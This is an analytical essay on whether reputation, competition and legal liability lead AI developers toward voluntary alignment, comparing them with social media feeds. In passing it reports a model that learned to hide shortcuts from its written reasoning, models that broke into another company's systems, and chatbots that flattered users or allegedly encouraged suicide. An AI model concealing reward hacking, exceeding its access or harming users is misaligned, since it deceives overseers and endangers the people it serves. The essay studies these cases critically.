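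### What developers disclose about themselves

In October 2026, Google disclosed a fault that outsiders could hardly have found. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It also openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which might have looked like an improvement.

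Google could have kept quiet, so fear of exposure does not easily explain this disclosure. Google may have wanted a reputation for candour among researchers, or thought that other developers should know about the error. The disclosure probably did Google little harm, since it concerned one training run and supported the company's existing policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also chose which error to publish. Still, Facebook's staff wrote up many similar findings about its feed, and the public learned of them only from leaks and lawsuits.

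Google's error also suggests a danger in relying on reputation. The penalty applied only to shortcuts that the model reported, and the model learned to report fewer of them. Customers and journalists can likewise punish only the faults they find out about. A company that loses sales whenever it reveals a fault has a reason to make its models safer, but also a reason to stop looking for faults or to keep the results to itself.

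Published rules for a model's behaviour make some faults easier to recognise. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and reorganised them in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency. Anyone can compare ChatGPT's answers with the document and complain when they differ. Having to publish rules can also improve them. Meta's guidelines for its chatbots were private until Reuters obtained them, and it is hard to imagine Meta publishing the passage that allowed romantic conversations with children.

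But a specification describes only what the developer intends. OpenAI had already told its models to avoid sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The company also writes the specification and can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

Some safety publications are no longer purely voluntary. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union, and says that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Only those additional practices are evidence of what OpenAI would do without legal requirements.

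### Anthropic's attempt to bind itself

A company may make promises sincerely and still break them when shareholders want higher profits. Anthropic has tried to prevent this with a share structure that gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. It set out this structure when it filed to go public in October 2026, as Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

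The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees cannot directly hold shares in the company, so they do not profit directly when its share price rises. On almost everything else, a holding company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

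Suppose Anthropic wanted to delay a profitable model for six months because of a doubtful test result. Investors who disagreed could sell their shares, which would make it harder to raise money, but they could not vote out the founders or choose a board majority that would release the model. This structure therefore allows the company to give up profit for the sake of caution. It also protects the founders if investors think they are being reckless, which weakens one of the ways a bad reputation is supposed to discipline a company.

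Zuckerberg's career shows that a founder's control is not enough. He has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, so no shareholder could have removed him for accepting a loss of interactions to limit reshares on Facebook in 2020, but he chose not to do so. Anthropic's trust adds a safeguard by giving people with no direct stake power over the board. But Anthropic can amend the trust's powers, and the arrangement has not yet been publicly tested by a disagreement between the trustees and the founders.

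### A campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November, they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

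The campaign put pressure on Anthropic when it was about to sell shares to the public. In a letter to MPs sixteen days later, White did not mention the statement, but she gave Anthropic's answer to much the same criticism. She wrote that Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and had just proposed principles for AI legislation that included a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself. She added that Anthropic had begun to take voluntary steps towards these principles. This is only a partial answer, because the signers objected to what Anthropic was building, and proposing a law does not stop Anthropic from building it.

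It is too early to say whether Anthropic has lost customers, staff or investors because of the statement. Amodei's latest proposals can't be credited to it, because they followed from a position he had taken two months before it appeared. If Anthropic gave up something it had previously insisted on, such as the pace of its own work on automating research, that would be more convincing evidence that the statement had affected the company's conduct.

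Critics could compare Anthropic's conduct with its own words because it had presented itself as the cautious developer. Altman ran into similar trouble when his assessors received less access than he had promised. A developer that never promises restraint cannot be accused of breaking its word, so reputation puts the most pressure on companies that have claimed to be safe. That pressure may make them keep their promises, but it may also discourage other companies from making any.

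### Do companies with feeds score worse?

If running a social media feed is a sign of carelessness or a cause of it, AI developers with feeds should have worse safety practices than those without. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence, publishes grades that allow a rough comparison. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of specialists, including Stuart Russell, gave eight developers letter grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

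| Developer | Score | Social media feed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Only Sora, which was a few months old |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | YouTube |
| xAI | 1.17 | X |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | None |
| Meta | 1.10 | Facebook and Instagram |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | None comparable |

Among the five American companies, those with established feeds averaged 1.45, while Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 2.49. This 1.04-point gap appears to support premise 4, but it depends on leaving out the three Chinese developers, which scored badly without having comparable feeds. Including them lowers the average for companies without feeds to 1.62 and shrinks the gap to 0.17 points.

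Even the American comparison could easily be a coincidence. If the order of the five companies were random, the two without established feeds would take the top two places one time in ten. The order also has other possible explanations. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its direction and attracted people who cared about safety. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies ranked last among the American ones, each have unusual control over their companies and a taste for risk, which may explain how they handle both their feeds and their AI.

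The scores also reflect the institute's outlook. It worries most about losing control of very powerful AI, so it rewards companies that publish plans and test results on that subject, and a company can publish a good deal without being much safer. The institute is still critical of Anthropic, its top scorer. Its president, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement against the company, which is consistent with the index because Anthropic's 2.67 is only a C+.

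Google owns one of the world's largest feeds, yet it scored much closer to OpenAI than to xAI or Meta, which makes it the hardest case for the view that running a feed explains low scores. Its score may reflect better habits across the company, since YouTube has the best record among the large feeds of changing its ranking without being forced to. Or it may just reflect the separate origins of Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind was independent and already interested in safety when Google bought it in 2014, and its researchers did not build YouTube's recommendations.

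## Does competition make voluntary alignment more or less likely?

AI developers compete hard, and people disagree about whether this makes voluntary alignment more likely. Optimists expect customers to leave a company whose models behave badly. They also expect a company with strict safety standards to push its rivals to match them, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Pessimists expect any company that spends time and money on alignment to fall behind those that don't.

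### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B must each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If one goes fast while the other is careful, the fast one wins most of the customers and earns 4, leaving 1 for the other. If both go fast, neither gains an advantage, accidents cost them both money, and each earns 2. The table gives A's earnings first.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
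|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop AI fast or carefully. If B is careful, A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if the companies aren't greedy, because the numbers could stand for influence over how AI develops instead of money.

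Now suppose that going fast costs a company 2, in lost customers or legal liability.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A goes fast | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B is careful, A now earns 3 by being careful and 2 by going fast. If B goes fast, A earns 1 by being careful and 0 by going fast. Caution is therefore the better choice whatever B does. Any cost above 1 would have the same effect, because a company would otherwise gain only 1 by going fast.

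The cost has to fall on both companies, though. If only A would lose customers over an accident, A will be careful and B will still go fast. A company that cares mainly about staying level with its rival may also go fast despite the cost. If the rival goes fast, being careful gives the company 1 and the rival 2, while going fast gives both 0.

Companies can sometimes escape the dilemma without any penalty because they face the same choice repeatedly. If A goes fast today and B responds by going fast from then on, A gains 1 today but loses 1 in every later round, when both earn 2 instead of 3. Caution is then the better choice if the companies can see what each other is doing and expect the contest to continue. Either condition could fail in AI, because companies train their models in private and some executives think that whoever gets ahead could stay ahead.

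### Weak and strong competition between feeds

Rivals to a large social network have to overcome network effects. Suppose a user values a better-aligned feed at $5 a month and contact with her friends at $20. If she moves alone, she gains $5 and loses $20. If she and her friends all moved together, each would be $5 better off, but nobody wants to go first. Facebook could therefore keep users who would have preferred a different feed. Bluesky lets its users choose how to rank posts but is still much smaller than X.

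TikTok got round this problem by showing people an endless stream of short videos from strangers, so new users did not need friends there. Instagram responded in 2020 with Reels, and YouTube with Shorts. Meta promoted Reels even though the format at first earned less than Instagram's others, so it was willing to give up revenue for a while to stop a rival from taking its users' time.

Feeds have faced both weak and strong competition, and neither has done much to align them. Network effects protected Facebook from rivals with better feeds, while TikTok pushed Instagram and YouTube to compete harder for attention. Fear of losing users did contribute to Facebook's 2018 change, which was partly meant to help those users. A company as profitable as YouTube could make its recommendations less addictive even if it lost some viewing time to TikTok, though some people think the competition rules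 this out. A monopoly wouldn't solve the problem either, because a company that sells advertising earns more from each extra minute people spend on its feed, whether or not it has rivals.

### A simulation of competing recommenders

Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, found that competition could improve matters in a simulated society of 1,000 people. Each person plays a prisoner's dilemma with their contacts, always either cooperating or cheating. People tend to copy contacts who are doing better than they are. They also try to replace contacts who cheat, and a recommender suggests the replacements.

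Carvalho measured engagement by how often people replaced a contact, and the good of society by the share who ended up cooperating. The aligned recommender suggested only people who cooperate. The engagement recommender suggested people at random, as a simple stand-in for a system trained to maximise replacements. Some people used neither recommender and picked a new contact from the contacts of the person they were dropping (the "local rule" in the table). The results are averages of 30 runs.

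| Recommenders at the start | Share cooperating at the end |
|---|---|
| Engagement only | 6% |
| Aligned only | 52% |
| Local rule only | 0% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% |
| 90% local rule, 10% aligned | 36% |
| 90% local rule, 10% engagement | 0% |

Competition between an aligned recommender and an engagement-maximising one did almost as well as a monopoly by the aligned recommender, and far better than a monopoly by its rival. The aligned recommender started with a tenth of the users and had about 56% by the end.

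This happened because the simulated users could see which of their contacts were doing well and copy their choice of recommender. They also kept all their contacts when they switched, so they didn't face the network effect that kept people on Facebook. And a good recommendation directly helped the user who received it, whereas much of social alignment helps other people, which gives users less reason to switch.

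The result also depended on some of the settings. At first, users' choice of recommender had a negligible effect, so Carvalho made them ten times as sensitive to how well their contacts were doing. This raised the chance that a user would copy a contact who was 20 points better off from about 52% to about 73%. The competing recommenders also followed fixed rules. Carvalho warns that a recommender that could learn might treat users well until it dominated the market and then exploit them.

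### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Customers can switch between AI models more easily than between social networks, so Carvalho's assumptions fit AI somewhat better. But Anthropic's case is strong evidence for the pessimists. In 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework, a policy on which tests its most capable models must pass and which safeguards they need. It promised to pause a model's training or release if the safeguards that the model's abilities called for were not in place.

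On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of measures that it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following that list "unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

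Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards required for future models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic had put its existing safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs", so it was reacting to expected costs rather than past ones.

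Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought the old promise was also distorting Anthropic's judgement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous enough to require a pause, because declaring that it was would have badly damaged the company. He thought pausing while the evidence was still ambiguous would look like crying wolf.

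Karnofsky also denied that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both companies would prefer mutual caution to a race. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If mutual caution would keep such a company in second place, it may prefer to race, and an agreement to slow down won't appeal to it unless something else changes what it stands to gain.

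### What did Anthropic give up?

The old promise was weaker than it looked, because the previous version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

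That difference matters even though both policies depend on what rivals do. Two companies that are each careful until the other goes fast can both stay careful indefinitely, but two that each go fast until they have proof that the other is careful may race forever. Anthropic's new position is less extreme than the second policy, because the company kept all its existing safeguards and promised to maintain some of them whatever its rivals did.

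It also made three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of safety, and delay if it must.
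- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These terms would rarely require Anthropic to delay. The first commitment applies only if Anthropic has a large lead, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. The third is more likely to apply, but it covers only safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for its competitor.

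Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He replied that he had meant the policy stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the wrong impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Another commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the money Karnofsky and Amodei stood to make from Anthropic.

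Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break its word. But he thought the company had broken promises that people relied on, and that by endorsing the logic of a race it would leave other developers less willing to make sacrifices. Williams and Freund feared others would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They came to see the revised policy as more honest than the old one, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

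The episode is better evidence of how competition affects companies' promises than of how it affects their safeguards. Anthropic removed no protection it was already using, and nobody knows whether it would have paused under the old policy. But its leaders had tried to bind the company, and they concluded that it could not stay bound while its rivals were not. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved.

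### Clauses about rivals

When METR first described safety frameworks in 2023, it included an exception for competition. It suggested that a developer might carry on in some circumstances if it thought the risks from others were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

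OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. Its framework requires safeguards before it releases a model with "high" capability in an area such as biology or hacking, and during development if the capability may be "critical". OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust these requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

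Those conditions would prevent a sudden collapse of standards, but standards could still decline gradually. Once one company has released a dangerous model, a second can argue that its own, slightly safer model adds little to the danger, and a third can say the same. The least careful developer therefore influences how far the others can lower their standards. Williams and Freund note that a rule like this gives a company a reason to understate the risk it adds.

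The same revision moved persuasion out of OpenAI's framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its other rules. The framework now prioritizes severe harms that are immediate or irreversible. The harms that critics attribute to feeds build up slowly, so even a developer that fully followed such a framework could neglect similar harms from AI.

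### Do safety standards spread?

Some of what the optimists predicted has happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed it. Anthropic says that some developers have also copied the kind of filter it uses to block help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety reports on their new models, and OpenAI followed Anthropic in letting assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's new policy requires a broader report every three to six months, covering some models used only by its staff. Karnofsky hopes other developers will copy this requirement too.

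But most of the practices that have spread, such as publishing a framework or a report, don't lose a company many customers or much time. No developer has similarly copied a promise from Anthropic that requires a significant sacrifice, and Anthropic has withdrawn its own promise to pause. Facebook and YouTube also accepted changes to their feeds more readily when they had little to lose.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down for safety despite competition. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a safety framework. OpenAI halted training for two weeks and paused its largest planned run, which is some evidence against his prediction. Axios reported that the company's framework required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI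 did not wait for its rivals to slow down too or use its exception for competition.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A rival that skipped this monitoring could use that computing power to make its models more capable. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

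OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to act, since its models had just broken into another company's systems, and the delay was short enough for it to launch GPT-6 Astra by late September. But OpenAI slowed down alone and stayed among the leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any company that makes sacrifices for safety must fall behind. A pause of a year or more would be a much harder test. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long and costly pause, and the slowdown Anthropic had reported by late September probably falls short of that.

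OpenAI has since asked for help in going further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for the company that developers largely set their own rules for now and need shared standards on when to slow or stop. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among developers with government measures that change their incentives. A company can make such proposals to look responsible while it carries on racing, but it would also want them if it was willing to be careful and afraid of being careful alone.

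### Rivals that give their models away

Any agreement among the leading American developers would leave out the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed ones. Users can remove many of the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. A developer that gives its model away also has fewer paying customers, so the risk of losing them, which makes both companies careful in the two-company game, may have little effect on it.

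OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan in April 2026 that the most advanced hacking abilities were unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long. This weakens the case for a long pause by one developer, because others may release similar abilities while it waits. A shorter delay could still be useful if a closed model can find software weaknesses months before an open one can, because its developer can use those months to help defenders repair them.

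Open-weight models may put less pressure on the leading developers than this suggests. According to Lehane, most of them compete on cost, control and speed of response, not on the most advanced abilities. A bank that wants to run a cheap model on its own computers would not have bought the most powerful closed model anyway. The pressure grows if open models catch up, because a developer that pauses would then lose more customers to them.

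### When does each side have the better case?

Competition, like reputation, favours alignment when a product's faults harm the customers themselves, and those customers can recognise the faults and easily switch. These conditions often hold for a business buying an AI agent, but less often for a person choosing a chatbot, since many people prefer one that flatters them.

The pessimists have the better case when an expensive safeguard mainly protects outsiders and companies cannot tell whether their rivals have adopted it. Their case is stronger still if developers believe a small lead could become permanent. These conditions are most likely to hold for the most powerful systems, which are the ones *Foom* discusses.

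Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that they are all careful, but it cannot inspect their laboratories. An assessor working inside the companies and trusted by every developer could provide that evidence without revealing trade secrets. Its reports would have to disclose more than METR's heavily redacted first report from inside Anthropic, and they would have to cover every serious competitor, including any that would rather race.

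## Can law and liability supply a motive that companies lack?

Alignment that a law or court compels is not voluntary, so anyone who answers *Foom* by pointing to regulators concedes part of its argument. But a company that fixes a fault because it fears a lawsuit still acts voluntarily. If that fear were strong enough to make developers align powerful AI, premise 5 would be false.

American social media companies had little to fear for most of their history, because of a law that Congress passed in 1996.

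### Why the law left feeds alone

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", which usually means its users. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook. Courts have also applied this rule to how websites rank posts. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook even if its algorithms had recommended posts by Hamas, because deciding which posts to show to whom is part of what a publisher does.

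When Zuckerberg considered wider limits on reshares in 2020, he had to worry about losing interactions but not much about being sued over the posts that spread. An AI developer without such protection from lawsuits has more to lose from a harmful product. Companies may therefore be more careful under ordinary law than their record with feeds suggests.

Plaintiffs' lawyers eventually found two ways around Section 230. One was to sue over the product's design instead of users' posts, on the theory that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations are the company's own work. The other was to sue over the company's public statements, since Meta's statements about safety are its own. Meta tried to stop the largest federal case days before the trial, but Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the appeals court refused to hear the appeal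 at that stage. The court said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued.

### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling the exploitation of children on its platforms. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman by designing addictive products, and awarded her $6 million in total.

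Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by mid-July Meta and YouTube were both appealing (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

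In August, the judge in the New Mexico case ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, a harm to the health or safety of the whole community. He ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to remedy the damage, which brought the total to $942 million. Meta must also limit minors in the state to a combined 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, and hide like counts from them by default. Meta said it would appeal (Gil, 2026, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*).

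The largest settlement came on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion. The trial, brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, was in its second week. Meta had earlier told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, nearly its entire market value, though legal experts thought such a sum unlikely or impossible. The settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg was due to testify, as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

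Meta denied the states' allegations but agreed to a long list of changes, described in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access to the apps between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours by default, stop showing how many likes minors' posts receive, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also offer young users a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm.

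Most of these changes limit how long teenagers use the apps, and few affect what the ranking optimizes for. Meta can still rank adults' feeds by predicted engagement, and a teenager's feed too unless the teenager chooses the alternative. The time limit is still much stronger than TikTok's prompts, because it applies by default and teenagers cannot dismiss it. TikTok's prompts reduced teenagers' use by about a minute and a half a day.

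The settlement also requires an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general. Meta accepted this auditor as part of a judgment that a court can enforce, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access when it likes. In this respect, the law has produced a stronger check on a social media company than any AI developer has accepted voluntarily.

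### Twenty-five billion dollars for misleading New Mexico

New Mexico had sued Meta separately in 2021 over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook had shared data on as many as 87 million people with a British political consultancy, which used it to build psychological profiles of voters. On 25 September 2026, a jury found that Meta and its leaders had made 26 misleading statements, including statements about who could see users' data and how the company handled hate speech and misinformation. In October, the judge set the penalty at $25 billion.

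The calculation is probably Meta's best ground for appeal. The jury multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them and arrived at more than 43 million violations. State law allows up to $5,000 for each, so the judge could have justified a penalty of more than $219 billion. The penalty he chose comes to about $570 per violation.

Dividing 43 million violations by 26 statements gives an average audience of at least 1.65 million people per statement. New Mexico had 2.1 million residents in 2020 and only 1.4 million active Facebook users. Some people may have read Meta's statements in the news, but an average audience that large is hard to believe. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), legal experts said Meta would probably argue that the judge should have counted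 only people who saw the statements. Meta had said that no more than $3.45 billion was warranted.

Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal, though no news of a filing had appeared by early December. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the penalty carries 15% annual interest, which would add $3.75 billion in the first year if the full amount stands.

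The companies have also won some cases. In November, a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). A Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July after the other defendants had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Before another Los Angeles trial could begin in the autumn, Meta settled during jury selection and Snap settled on 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). No second jury there has therefore tested the theory about addictive design.

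### How late, and how large?

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $550 million a day. The table shows how long Meta took to bring in each sum at that rate.

| Case | Amount | Time to bring in at Meta's 2025 rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, addictive design | $6 million, including Google's share | About 16 minutes | Under appeal |
| New Mexico, harm to children | $942 million | Under 2 days | Meta plans to appeal |
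| 47 states, harm to children | Up to $17.1 billion | 31 days | Settled |
| New Mexico, misleading statements | $25 billion | 45 days | Appeal expected |

The last two sums would matter to any company, but Meta will pay the states over ten years. Equal instalments would be about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. Meta expects to spend at least $125 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI.

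The penalties were also slow to arrive. Meta's own study linked Facebook to depression and anxiety in 2020, though the company disputes the method. In 2021 the press reported on Instagram's research about teenage girls, in 2023 the states sued, and in March 2026 the first verdicts came, roughly six years after the study. The New Mexico penalty over Cambridge Analytica came eight years after a whistleblower exposed the scandal. Regulators can move faster. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over related privacy failures in 2019. Facebook's staff understood by the spring of 2019 that rewarding angry comments and reshares was a problem, but none of the 2026 awards punished Facebook for doing so.

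A penalty deters less the later it comes, even when everyone expects it. Suppose a feature earns a company $1 billion a year and has a 50% chance of eventually drawing a $10 billion court penalty. The company discounts future money at 10% a year. If the penalty would come after eight years, the earnings until then are worth about $5.3 billion today and the expected penalty about $2.3 billion, so the company profits by keeping the feature. If the penalty would come after two years, the figures are $1.7 billion and $4.1 billion, and the company would do better to remove it.

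The managers who approve a harmful feature may also have left by the time the company pays. But executives at other companies have now seen what Meta owes, and they may expect courts to be quicker and harsher next time. That expectation is the main way the 2026 cases could encourage voluntary alignment.

### The case against the verdicts

Some critics of Meta think it should have won. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but argues that the March verdicts would make Section 230 irrelevant without repealing it. The article argues that nobody would be addicted to an Instagram that showed only videos of paint drying, even if it still had infinite scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. It concludes that the harm must come from what users post, and that the "design" in these lawsuits is only a way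 of presenting those posts.

Every website makes such choices. A search engine ranks its results, and a small forum has to put some posts above others, even if it shows the newest first. Techdirt argues that if each choice can be a defective product, lawyers can use the theory against sites that cannot afford a defence like Meta's.

The thought experiment shows that design does no harm without content, but design can still matter once the content is there. When Piccardi and colleagues made hostile political posts more or less prominent in people's feeds on X, those people's feelings about the other party changed, even though the researchers had written none of the posts. A court can reasonably ask who is responsible for that change. Techdirt's legal argument is more persuasive than its argument about what causes the harm, because publishers choose what to show people, and courts had long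 understood Section 230 to protect that choice.

The worry about small sites also applies to alignment, because broad liability could discourage some of the experiments that might improve feeds. A value-ranked feed is a new design choice, and a company's lawyers may prefer one like everyone else's. The experiment in which hiding toxic posts made people more anxious suggests that a well-meant change could give plaintiffs a case.

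### Europe regulates the design directly

European regulators can act without proving to a jury that a platform injured a particular teenager. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion. The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, although few people ever change such a setting.

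In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. Gil reports that in July, EU regulators told Meta to make Facebook and Instagram less addictive. The Act took effect for the largest platforms in 2023, so regulators took about three years to address the design of feeds. That is faster than the American lawsuits but slow compared with AI development.

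### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot?

Section 230 defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. When ChatGPT answers a question, OpenAI's model writes the words, so OpenAI looks like the provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this possibility at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, suggesting that AI goes beyond selecting other people's content when it writes poetry or polemics.

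Legal experts say the law does not apply to AI models and that developers could face ordinary claims for negligence and defective products, according to *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026). A developer might still argue that the law protects answers that only pass on what others wrote, such as a quotation from a website or a summary of users' reviews. The protection would be strongest for such answers and weakest when a chatbot invents an accusation or encourages someone to hurt themselves.

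Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case against a chatbot company in October 2024. She sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, and Google, which had close ties to it, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of the characters and died by suicide. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and Section 230 was not central to the case. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the speech argument at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so her case will not produce a ruling on who is liable for what a chatbot writes.

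In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without enough testing. OpenAI denied responsibility and said Adam had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, some over suicides and others over delusions.

These cases moved faster than the ones against Meta, and the companies responded before any court ordered them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting anyone under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which affected roughly a tenth of its users. Both companies also faced public anger and the prospect of new laws, so the lawsuits may not deserve all the credit. Still, Character.AI was willing to give up those users under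 threat of liability, and Facebook, which Section 230 protects, is not known to have made a comparable sacrifice to change its ranking.

The main lawsuits concern identifiable people and products already in use, so they are a good test of liability for chatbots but not for the more powerful systems in *Foom*'s argument.

### Harms that a lawsuit cannot repair

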